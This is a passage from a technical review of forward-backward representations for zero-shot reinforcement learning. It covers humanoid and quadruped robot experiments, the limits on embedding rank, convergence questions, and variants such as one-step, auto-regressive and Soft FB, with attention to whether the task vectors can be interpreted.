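Tirinzoni and colleagues also mixed the vectors of two rewards, $z_\beta=\beta z_1+(1-\beta)z_2$, and watched videos of the results as $\beta$ went from 0 to 1. The behavior changed smoothly, and the mixtures often combined the two tasks, for example running with the left hand up or moving while spinning.

Mixing task vectors mixes the rewards behind them (here, the sharpened rewards $\tilde r$), as in Touati and Ollivier's combined tasks, so someone who averages "run" and "raise the left hand" is asking for both. The videos show that the trained policy can carry out such requests, which is a real achievement on a humanoid body, but they don't show that the space has a meaningful geometry or that every point between two behaviors has its own meaning.

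In the two-state example, the best policy jumps from R to L as soon as L has the higher reward, with no behavior in between. Running with a raised hand works because one reward depends on the legs and the other on the arm. If two tasks need the same limbs in different places, a smooth change in the vector could still cause an abrupt change in behavior, or a compromise that satisfies neither task.

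### BFM-Zero: the same method on a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. They trained the networks in simulation and then ran them on the robot without further learning. For motion data, they used 40 long recordings from the LAFAN1 collection, totaling about 2.4 hours and adapted to the robot's proportions.

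Real hardware required several changes:

- The robot's sensors provide 64 numbers, while the simulator offers another 463, including body height and velocities. The policy uses only the sensor readings and a short history of them. $F$, $B$ and the discriminator also use the simulator's information, since only training and prompting need them.
- Each simulation had slightly different masses, friction and joint positions, and the researchers added sensor noise and random pushes, so that the policy would not depend on the exact physics of the simulator.
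- The policy's objective gained a third term, the value of avoiding joint limits, jerky commands, collisions between body parts and slipping feet.
- Training ran in 1,024 simulations at once, with networks of about 440 million parameters. $B$ itself has only 0.2 million.

The third term made almost no difference to the scores in simulation, but without it the real robot was highly unstable. With this term, the policy is trained on three objectives, and the task in $z$ is only one of them. Because $B$ needs information that the robot cannot sense, anyone who wanted to follow the decoded reward while the robot moves would first have to estimate the missing quantities.

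These changes made BFM-Zero perform worse in simulation than a version with full information and fixed physics. Li and colleagues found that it was 2.5% worse at tracking, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on rewards. The drop was probably largest for reward prompts because the test rewards are zero in most states, and because the states used to compute $z$ came from simulations with different physics. When Li and colleagues recomputed $z$ for "stand still" with different random samples, a few of the resulting vectors produced very poor behavior.

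On the physical robot, BFM-Zero followed walks, dances, fighting moves and sports, including motions estimated from ordinary video. The average tracking error over six motions was 1.14 radians, compared with 0.80 in simulation. This error combines all joints, and if spread evenly it would be about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation.

The robot also moved through a series of target poses without planned transitions, and when a pose was impossible it settled into a similar one. Reward prompts set its walking speed and direction and the heights of its wrists and pelvis, and adding two rewards together made it walk backward with its arms raised. Li and colleagues show these results in pictures and videos but don't give success rates for poses or rewards on the robot.

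In some demonstrations, $z$ stayed fixed at the T-pose while people pushed the robot, kicked it and pulled it to the ground. After a hard shove, it drew in its arms, took several quick running steps, slowed down and spread its arms again. The policy had no separate instruction for recovering. An observer watching the robot run would have guessed a different goal from the one in $z$, so in this case $z$ was a much better guide to the goal than the behavior was.

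One result is evidence against treating $z$ as a stable name for a task. When $z$ was computed from different samples of states for the same reward, "one hand low, the other at medium height", the robot adopted visibly different postures. Li and colleagues describe these as a collection of possible solutions, which seems fair for a loosely defined reward. But the user's request was the same each time, and the vectors differed because of sampling noise.

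For the same reward function, performance also depended on where the sampled states came from. Vectors computed from LAFAN1 states worked better for walking forward, backward and sideways, while those computed from the agent's own training states worked better for turning, crouching and moving with a low body, which are rarer in the recordings.

### What the word "explainable" rests on

*BFM-Zero* calls its representation of movement "explainable" in the abstract, and later interpretable and structured. To support this, it presents a t-SNE map in which vectors from similar motions lie close together, and another map that places vectors for tracking, rewards and poses on a sphere. It also reports that the midpoint between two vectors produced a recognizable intermediate movement, both in simulation and on the robot, and it measures in an appendix how well the vectors separate types of motion.

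Li and colleagues went further than Meta Motivo in measuring what the embedding encodes. They cut the LAFAN1 recordings into ten-second clips, embedded each one, and averaged the vectors for each type of motion, such as dancing or falling and getting up. They then assigned each clip to the type with the nearest average. This was correct for 78.8% of the clips, so the embedding carries information about the type of motion.

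How much it carries is harder to say, because many clips come from the same recording, with the same performer and often the same movements, which makes them easy to group. Each clip also contributed to the average it was compared with. A fair test would hold out whole recordings. It would also compare $B$ with raw joint angles or an untrained network, because a dance and a fall differ so much that almost any description of the body could separate them.

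The midpoint experiments have the same explanation as the mixtures in Meta Motivo. Li and colleagues moved along the surface of the sphere rather than in a straight line, but the midpoints of both paths between two vectors of equal length point in the same direction. For two reward prompts, that direction again corresponds to an equal mixture of the two rewards.

The best argument for "explainable" is the paper's decoding formula, in which Li and colleagues write the reward for each $z$ as a weighted sum of learned features. None of the four checks uses this formula. They sort vectors by the motions that went into them or the movements that come out, and never decode a vector of unknown origin. The linear readouts that Yan and colleagues fitted to a retrained BFM-Zero come closer to such a test, because they look for quantities that a person had named beforehand.

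So the word is justified if it means that users can specify tasks in a form they understand. A person can write a reward, pick a pose or choose a clip, and the robot will usually do something sensible. There is still little evidence that someone could take an unknown vector from the robot and explain it.

### Searching for a better vector

When the formula for $z$ gives a poor result, one can search for a better vector by trial and error without changing the networks. Li and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method*, which tries many vectors near the current one, keeps the best few, and draws the next round of candidates around them.

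In their test, the robot had to balance on one leg with an extra 4 kg fixed to its torso. With the original vector $B(g)$, it lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. The researchers then searched for a vector that kept the right foot at least 15 cm off the ground without unwanted contact, and with that vector the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. In a second test, they adjusted a sequence of vectors for a leap on ground with different friction, which reduced the tracking error by about 29%.

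Like other vectors tuned for performance, the adjusted vector represents the goal less accurately than the original. The adjustment compensates for a physical weight that the networks don't account for, but a reader who decoded the new vector might mistake the adjustment for a new goal, such as leaning to one side.

Search also helps to explain why longer vectors can hurt. Li and colleagues trained models with vectors of different lengths (lower errors and higher returns are better):

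| Length of $z$ | Tracking error | Pose error | Return on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.40 | 1.69 | 214 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 273 |
| 512 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 307 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 252 |

The longest vectors gave the best tracking but a lower return on reward tasks than the 512-dimensional ones. On several walking tasks where the 1,024-dimensional model had done badly, a search found vectors that matched or beat those of the 32- and 256-dimensional models. With only two training runs per length, small differences in the table don't mean much, but the improvement after searching is hard to explain unless the model had already learned suitable policies that the formula failed to find.

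### Robots without motion recordings

Nobody has hours of motion-capture data for a four-legged robot. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains FB without any recordings for the Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 joints. Exploring with random vectors produced little variety in behavior and made the robot drag its feet. A penalty for dragging improved the gait but reduced the variety even more, probably because standing still is the easiest way to avoid dragging.

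Their solution is to practice on rare states. They estimate how often each kind of state occurs in the data so far, written $q(s)$, and draw goals for exploration with a probability that rises as $q$ falls:

$$z=B(s),\qquad s\sim q(s)^{-\beta},\quad\beta=2.$$

A state that is half as common is thus four times as likely to be the next goal. In practice, the density covers only a few variables the researchers chose: forward and sideways speed for walking tasks, and the direction of gravity for body-tilting tasks.

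Across 17 walking tasks, the method scored higher on average than the other exploration methods, and the advantage was largest at high speeds. On tilting tasks it did about as well as the best alternative, better at steep angles and worse at small ones. Hu and colleagues then ran it on the real robot, using a joystick for control. Each joystick command defines a reward for a certain speed, tilt and height, and the formula turns the reward into a vector. The robot could walk forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees, a combination nobody had demonstrated to it.

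The designers' choice of variables plays a similar role here to the choice of clips for a humanoid. $B$ still takes the whole state as input, but the agent has practiced mostly on differences in speed or tilt, so those are the goals it can be expected to carry out well. Knowing which variables the designers chose for exploration therefore helps in interpreting the agent's vectors.

### A catalog of vectors with known behavior

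In a second paper, *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, the three researchers who had drawn practice tasks from recorded behavior searched for many solutions instead of one (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026). They used *quality-diversity* search, which looks for good solutions that differ in ways a person has specified. They divided two named properties of behavior, such as the ant's horizontal and vertical position in a maze, into a grid of 50 by 50 cells. For each cell, the search stored the best vector found so far whose policy's behavior falls in that cell. New candidates were slightly altered copies of stored vectors.

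They tested this on 18 tasks with simpler bodies, namely a Walker, a HalfCheetah, an ant in a maze and a robot arm that moves a cube. The usual approach searches over the weights of a policy network, about 20,000 of them, whereas an FB vector here has 50 coordinates. On the Walker and HalfCheetah, searching over $z$ was faster than searching over weights but only a little better. In the maze and with the cube, every method that searched over network weights failed almost completely, while searching over $z$ filled much of the grid with good solutions.

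Bendib and colleagues also compared a trained FB model with an untrained one of the same design, a comparison missing from the humanoid maps. They drew 10,000 random vectors and counted how many cells the resulting behaviors reached with each model. The trained model reached many more, so the variety comes from training and not from the shape of the network or the sphere. Mixing two stored vectors also produced useful new behaviors, while mixing the weights of two policy networks did not.

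Such a grid is more useful for reading vectors than a map of clusters, because each stored vector comes with a measured description of what its policy did, in terms that a person chose. One could compare an unfamiliar vector with its nearest neighbors in the grid, then run its policy to check. But the descriptions only cover behavior. If an ant ends up in a certain corner, the grid doesn't show whether the vector rewards being in that corner or something else that the ant can get there.

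The FB model also learns to produce varied behavior before it learns to find the right behavior for a reward. Bendib and colleagues saved the model every 40,000 training steps and measured each checkpoint's quality-diversity score and its return from ordinary reward prompts. The quality-diversity score rose steeply by the first checkpoint and soon leveled off, while the return kept improving long afterwards. A partly trained model can therefore look impressive when someone samples or mixes its vectors, even though the vector it computes for a given reward still selects the wrong policy.

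## 2025–2026: can one finite embedding hold every reward?

For some rewards, more training cannot fix an FB model that computes a vector selecting the wrong policy. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, whose title turns that of the 2021 paper into a question, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) conclude that no representation with vectors of any practical length can do this. They also doubt that FB training converges to a solution, and they propose a simpler method that does not try to find the best policy for every reward. Two other groups kept more of FB's original aim and changed what the task vector can express.

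### One coordinate for every state-action pair

The optimality theorem assumes that $F^{\top}B$ matches the successor measure exactly. Touati and Ollivier had shown that one coordinate per state-action pair is enough for an exact match in a finite environment. Zheng and colleagues proved that this is the minimum number of coordinates.

To see why, fix a policy $\pi$ and count rewards from the current state and action, as both papers do. The Q-values then determine the reward:

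$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

Two different rewards therefore never have the same Q-values under the same policy. In an FB agent, the reward affects these Q-values only through $z_r$, so each reward needs its own task vector. A reward is a list of $n$ independent numbers, one for each state-action pair. Because the formula for $z_r$ is linear, some different rewards must share a task vector if $z_r$ has fewer than $n$ entries. Zheng and colleagues express this using *rank*, the number of independent rows in a matrix. The successor measure has rank $n$, but a product of $F$ and $B$ has rank at most $d$.

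If $B$ takes only states and the count starts one step later, one coordinate per state can be enough, as in the two-state example. That example needs both coordinates, because with only one, the discounted times in L and R would have the same ratio for every action. But when the goal is R, staying in L gives times of $(1,1)$ and switching gives $(0,2)$.

It was already known from the 2021 paper that no finite length is enough in a continuous space, so the new result mainly settles the question for finite environments. The limit comes from the length of the vectors, so a larger network does not help. Once $d$ equals the number of state-action pairs, any $B$ with linearly independent vectors gives an exact representation if $F$ matches it, so exactness does not make an agent's coordinates more likely to have meanings we can name.

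All this concerns *every* reward. Reaching single goals takes far less, as the ring of cells showed with two coordinates. Touati and Ollivier also describe a more extreme construction. Give each state $g$ a different nonzero vector $B(g)$, and let

$$F(s,a,B(g))=\begin{cases}B(g)&\text{if } a \text{ is the best action for reaching } g \text{ from } s,\\-B(g)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The best action then always has a positive score and the others a negative one. In the corridor, $B$ could be the cell number, and one coordinate would be enough for the robot to reach any cell by the shortest path.

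But $F^{\top}B$ would no longer predict visits, and $z$ would be only a label. Since $1+2=3$, adding the vectors for cells 1 and 2 would send the robot to cell 3. The number of coordinates an agent needs therefore depends on whether its user wants only to name goals or also to combine them.

### Rewards that leave no trace

Zheng and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted Q-values can be arbitrarily large if $d$ is smaller than the number of state-action pairs. In that case, some nonzero reward has the task vector $z = 0$, so the predicted Q-value $F^{\top}z$ is zero for every action, but the true optimal Q-function is not zero. Multiplying this reward by any positive constant multiplies the error by the same constant.

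The two-state example shows this if we keep only the constant coordinate, with $B=1$ in both states. Let the reward be $-1$ in L and 1 in R. The average reward over the data is zero, so $z=0$ and the predicted value of every action is zero, but the true value of going to R and staying there is 2. If the rewards are $-1{,}000$ and 1,000 instead, the true value is 2,000 and the prediction is still zero.

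The main problem is that the agent has no basis for choosing an action, whatever the scale of the reward. Touati and Ollivier had listed this among the limitations of their method, noting that FB treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. The phrase "arbitrarily large" overstates the problem, because scaling up the reward changes neither the best policy nor what the agent does, and the 2021 error bound also grows with the largest reward.

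The proof guarantees that such rewards exist, but not that anyone would want to use them. On the two-coordinate clock, a reward of 1 at even hours and $-1$ at odd hours gives $z=0$, though few users would ask for it. But the ordinary request to reach the nearer of 12 and 6 also gives $z=0$. To find out how much a given agent loses, we have to compare the decoded reward with the intended one on the tasks that matter.

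### Does training settle down?

The third criticism concerns the training process. Suppose we evaluate a fixed policy by repeatedly applying one-step updates to two different sets of predictions. If the two sets differ by at most $\delta$ before an update, they differ by at most $\gamma\delta$ after it. An update with this property is a *contraction*, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point.

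Zheng and colleagues proved that FB's update lacks this property. Applying the same rotation to the outputs of both $F$ and $B$ leaves every product $F^{\top}B$ unchanged, so the original and rotated agents make identical predictions. But the policy depends on $F^{\top}z$, which changes because $z$ is not rotated. The two agents can therefore choose different actions, and their predictions then differ after the next update, whereas a contraction would have kept them identical.

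In the two-state example with R as the goal, staying in L scores 1 and switching scores 2. If we rotate $F$ and $B$ by 90° but leave $z$ unchanged, staying in L still scores 1 but switching scores 0, so the agent now stays in L. This is correct for the task that $z$ now represents, because with the rotated $B$ it decodes to a reward of 1 in L and 0 in R.

The proof does not settle whether the update converges. Zheng and colleagues note that an update can reach a fixed point without being a contraction, but that the usual convergence proof does not apply. They suggest trying other tools, such as the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem.

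They attribute the difficulty to the circular relation between the policy and the prediction of its future. This circle is harmless on its own, however, if $B$ does not change. In a finite environment with $B$ fixed, an exact update of $F$ changes the scores as follows:

$$F(s,a,z)^{\top}z\;\leftarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r_z(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}F(s',a',z)^{\top}z\big],$$

where $r_z$ is the decoded reward. This is ordinary value iteration, which is a contraction. The scores converge for vectors of any length, and apart from ties the policies and $F$ then converge too. The hard case is training $F$ and $B$ together, since each change in $B$ can also change the reward that every $z$ stands for. It follows that a task vector saved early in training may name a different task later, and a reader should decode it with the $B$ that produced it.

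### The three-state test

Zheng and colleagues looked for convergence in a small environment with three states. The agent starts in one state, where it can stay or move to either of the other two, and it can never leave those two. Each state has three actions, which makes nine state-action pairs, so they set the embedding length to $d=9$, where an exact solution exists. They computed the successor measures exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

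One of their checks tests whether the network's $F$ stays the same when a reward is rescaled or shifted. Neither change affects the best policy, so neither should affect the predicted future. For example, tripling the reward of 0 in L and 1 in R and then adding 2 gives rewards of 2 and 5, which moves $z$ from $(0,\,0.71)$ to $(1.41,\,3.54)$. An exact $F$ must give the same output for both vectors, as long as the best actions are unique. The score for switching from L still rises from 2 to 10, which is three times the old value plus 2 for each unit of discounted time.

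After 100,000 training steps, FB's errors had leveled off above zero. The squared error was 0.04 in the visit densities and 0.0001 in the check. The divergence between the learned and optimal policies was 0.01, about the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. These errors are small, but an exact solution was available in this setting. They persisted when Zheng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the form of the network or the loss, and they also appeared in a ring of five states.

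The test does not show that the circular relation causes the errors. The network for $F$ had three layers of only 32 units each, and it had to make correct predictions for every $z$, including abrupt changes where the best action switches. It might have failed even with the optimal policies supplied. The variations did not test the effect of network size separately.

The soft choice of actions is another possible cause. During training, the learner multiplied the scores by 0.005 before turning them into probabilities, so a lead of 10 points changed the odds between two actions by only about 5%. The exact solution assumes the agent always takes the best action. Under a soft choice, even a perfect learner would fail the rescaling part of the check, because larger rewards make the agent favor higher-scoring actions more strongly. Larger multipliers reduced the error, but no setting removed it.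 Training the same network on successor measures of known optimal policies, with $B$ fixed, would show how much of the error comes from the network.

### One-step FB

Their alternative, *one-step FB*, breaks the circle by fixing the policy whose future $F$ predicts. It uses the policy $\pi_\beta$ that collected the data:

$$M^{\pi_\beta}(s,a,dx)\approx F_\beta(s,a)^{\top}B_\beta(x)\,\rho(dx),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_aF_\beta(s,a)^{\top}z.$$

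The algorithm differs from FB only in that $F$ no longer takes $z$ as an input and the next action in the loss comes from the data instead of from $\pi_z$. The task vector is still the average of $r(x)B_\beta(x)$. The score $F_\beta^{\top}z_r$ is now the value of taking an action once and then following the policy that collected the data. Choosing the action with the highest score is one step of improvement on that policy, which gives the method its name.

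Training is much easier because the target never moves. In the three-state test, all errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps. But these errors measure the distance to the data collector's Q-function, which can be far from the optimal one.

The corridor example from the beginning shows what one step of policy improvement can miss. The charger in cell 4 gives a reward of 10, and the puddle in cell 3 gives a reward of −4. Suppose the data come from a robot that steps left or right at random.

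| Cell and first action | Value if the robot then acts optimally | One-step score |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left | 1.5 | −0.07 |
| Cell 1, right | 3 | −0.21 |
| Cell 2, left | 1.5 | −0.07 |
| Cell 2, right | 6 | −0.79 |

A robot that moves at random often wanders back into the puddle after crossing it, so crossing scores poorly. The one-step agent goes to the left wall and stays there. A competent robot would cross once and stay at the charger.

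The task vector still decodes to the correct reward, with $-4$ for the water and 10 for the charger, so reading the goal is no harder than before. Predicting the behavior is harder, because $F_\beta^{\top}B_\beta$ describes where the data collector, rather than this agent, would go. Someone who watches the robot sit by the wall would also guess the wrong goal.

The coordinates of $B_\beta$, however, can become more stable across training runs. Touati and Ollivier explain that, for a single policy, one can rotate the embeddings after training into a standard form, the *singular value decomposition*. It orders the coordinates by how much of the successor measure each accounts for, and it is unique up to signs if no two are equally important. Each coordinate would then measure the same thing in two exact runs on the same data, even though no one has named what it measures. Ordinary FB cannot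 have this form for all its policies at once, because they share one $B$.

### The benchmark scores

Zheng and colleagues compared one-step FB with six other methods, including HILP, TD-JEPA and ICVF, which learns values for many intended goals from recorded transitions. They used five million transitions from RND exploration for Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and the Jaco arm, and a million from a noisy expert for the other domains. Each result is an average over eight random seeds, or four when the input is images.

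| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah (return) | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped (return) | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm (return) | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant in a large maze (success) | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters (success) | 16% | 11% | 29% |
| Moving a cube (success) | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| Scene with several objects (success) | 6% | 8% | 19% |
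| Moving a cube, images (success) | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Scene, images (success) | 13% | 16% | 11% |

One-step FB clearly beat FB on the Cheetah, Quadruped and Jaco arm. Most of the other differences, including the two in FB's favor, are small compared with the variation between seeds. Averaging the ratios would be misleading, because a rise from 2% to 3% would count as a 50% gain.

The FB baseline was also weak. In the 2022 benchmark, which also used RND data, FB scored well above what one-step FB achieved here on Walker and Cheetah, and even random features beat one-step FB's result on Quadruped. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because earlier papers disagreed about the scores, and they tuned several settings for each domain. The comparison is therefore fair within their code, but it does not show how one-step FB would compare with the strongest FB implementation.

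These gains do not support the argument about vector length, since one-step FB uses vectors as short as FB's and also leaves out most rewards. Lengthening its vectors from 25 to 512 coordinates did not consistently help either. The gains fit the argument about training better.

One-step FB improves on the data collector only once, so it should depend heavily on the data. In the ant mazes, both FB and one-step FB did worse on data from highly suboptimal behavior, but data that recorded the mazes only in pieces made little difference to either. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the suboptimal data add noise to the calculation of $z$. For one-step FB, such data would also distort the Q-values, as in the corridor.

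### Features that depend on the task

Another answer to the limited length of $z$ is to use its coordinates more flexibly. Plain FB describes every reward by its correlations with the same $d$ features. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, the paper that introduced advantage weighting to FB, also divides $z$ and $B$ into four or eight blocks and computes them in order:

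$$z_1=\mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s)B_1(s)],\qquad z_2=\mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s)B_2(s,z_1)],\qquad z_3=\mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s)B_3(s,z_1,z_2)],\;\dots$$

These are *auto-regressive features*. If the first block indicates that the rewards are in the top-left corner of a maze, the second can use features that distinguish places within that corner. Cetin and colleagues proved that the optimality theorem still holds when the factorization is exact, and that two blocks are enough to represent any rule, linear or nonlinear, for turning rewards into vectors.

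Auto-regressive features are still subject to the requirement that Zheng and colleagues proved, because for any one $z$ the product $F^{\top}B$ has rank at most $d$. But they change which rewards a short vector can represent. There is reason to expect a benefit when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because the time an agent spends in each state then depends mostly on its policy and hardly on where it starts. In plain FB, one shared $B$ has to describe the long-run patterns of all policies.

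The clock shows how an extra coordinate can help. Let $z_1$ be the usual pair of coordinates, which point in some direction, and let $B_2$ be the cosine of twice the angle between a cell and that direction. A single goal at 2 and a pair of goals at 12 and 4 have the same $z_1$, but now $z_2$ separates them:

| Vector | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Where the decoded reward is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 2 |
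| Reach the nearer of 12 and 4 | (0.5, 0.87) | −1 | 11, 12, 4 and 5 |
| Sum of the vectors for 12 and 4 | (0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 2 |

The second row is still blurred, but the reward now has two peaks near the right places. Plain FB would need four coordinates to make this distinction in every direction.

As the last row shows, adding the two single-goal vectors no longer gives the vector for both goals, because each $z_2$ was computed relative to a different direction. To combine tasks, the user has to add the rewards first and compute a new vector. A later coordinate also has no meaning without the earlier ones, so a direction that stands for height in one task may stand for something else in another. A computer can still recover the goal with the decoding formula if we use $B(s,z)$ throughout. But a person who compares two vectors coordinate by coordinate will learn less than before.

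In the experiments, auto-regressive features helped moderately, mainly on tasks that required spatial precision or differed from the behavior in the data. The relative gain was 15% on goal-reaching with the Jaco arm. Cetin and colleagues concluded that expressivity was "not a key limiting factor" in the environments they tested. If FB failed mainly because its task vector loses information about the reward, a more expressive vector should have helped more. But auto-regressive training is noisier, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

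### Soft FB and objectives that are not sums

Even a vector that holds every reward would miss some objectives, because not every objective can be expressed as a reward. "Visit as many different places as possible" depends on how the agent divides its time among states, so assigning each state a fixed value can't express it. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends FB to such objectives. A *general utility* is any differentiable function of the successor measure, and a sum of rewards is a special case.

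Plain FB fails here because its policies normally choose one action in each state. For a summed reward, some policy of this kind is always optimal. But if there is one state with two actions and the aim is to use both equally often, the best policy chooses at random. Always taking the highest-scoring action does not produce that policy.

*Soft FB* therefore adds a bonus for unpredictability, or *entropy*. The policy becomes

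$$\pi_z(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(F(s,a,z)^{\top}z+H_z(s,a)\big),$$

where $H_z$ is the discounted entropy that the policy will earn later, which a separate network learns to predict. Suppose that both actions lead back to the same state and one earns $w$ more than the other. The agent then picks the better action 50% of the time for $w=0$, 73% for $w=1$ and 99.3% for $w=5$. To keep the vectors within a bounded region, Bagatella and colleagues shrink a vector of length $w$ to length $w/(1+w)$. At the center of this region the agent acts at random, and towards the surface it becomes deterministic.

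An exact Soft FB representation provably contains a nearly optimal policy for every general utility. Any policy $\pi$ that gives every action nonzero probability is the best response to the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, because another policy's expected reward plus entropy in a state equals minus its divergence from $\pi$. Every such policy therefore has a task vector.

The guarantee cannot be met in practice because, as Bagatella and colleagues note, it needs infinitely long vectors. Zheng and colleagues describe the same limit. In Bagatella and colleagues' working version, $B$ also takes only the state as input, so it cannot generally express a reward that depends on the action, such as $\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

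A formula still gives $z$ for a summed reward, with or without an entropy bonus, and the earlier ways of computing a vector from a demonstration still work. Other utilities generally require a search. In a simple test environment, Bagatella and colleagues tried 1,024 random vectors for each objective, estimated where each policy would spend its time, and kept the best one. The product $F^{\top}B$ can supply this estimate, but they found it often inaccurate and got better results with a separate generative model of the visits. Forecasts of an agent's behavior based on $F^{\top}B$ may therefore be inaccurate too.

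In this environment, the agent jumps to a point on a plane and stays there. With the generative model, Soft FB and FB both scored 0.99 on a summed reward. Soft FB scored 0.90 on exploring the whole plane, compared with 0.37 for FB, and 0.83 on imitating an agent that acts partly at random, compared with 0.77 for FB. On a task with a constraint, Soft FB averaged 0.65 and FB averaged zero, but Soft FB's scores varied widely and there were only three seeds.

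They then trained on exploration data for the Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and maze. On ordinary rewards, Soft FB with long vectors matched FB, and on the Quadruped it did better. Its advantage in exploration depended on the measure. The entropy of the Walker's states rose from 12.6 with FB to 14.0 with Soft FB, while the entropy of its states and actions together rose from 9.9 to 18.0. Random actions increase the combined entropy even if the body reaches no new positions, so the entropy of states alone is better evidence of exploration.

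Soft FB makes the goal slightly easier to read from a vector $z$ computed from a reward. $B$ still represents states as places to be reached, and the direction of $z$ still decodes to a reward. The length of $z$, which most FB implementations fix, now indicates how strictly the agent pursues that reward.

A vector found by search is harder to interpret, because it decodes to a reward that produces the desired mixture of behavior, and this reward may look nothing like the objective. In the example with one state and two actions, the best vector for using both actions equally is zero, which decodes to zero reward everywhere. A reward uncorrelated with $B$ also gives a zero vector, so a reader cannot tell whether the vector was chosen to produce random behavior or came from a reward that the embedding could not represent.
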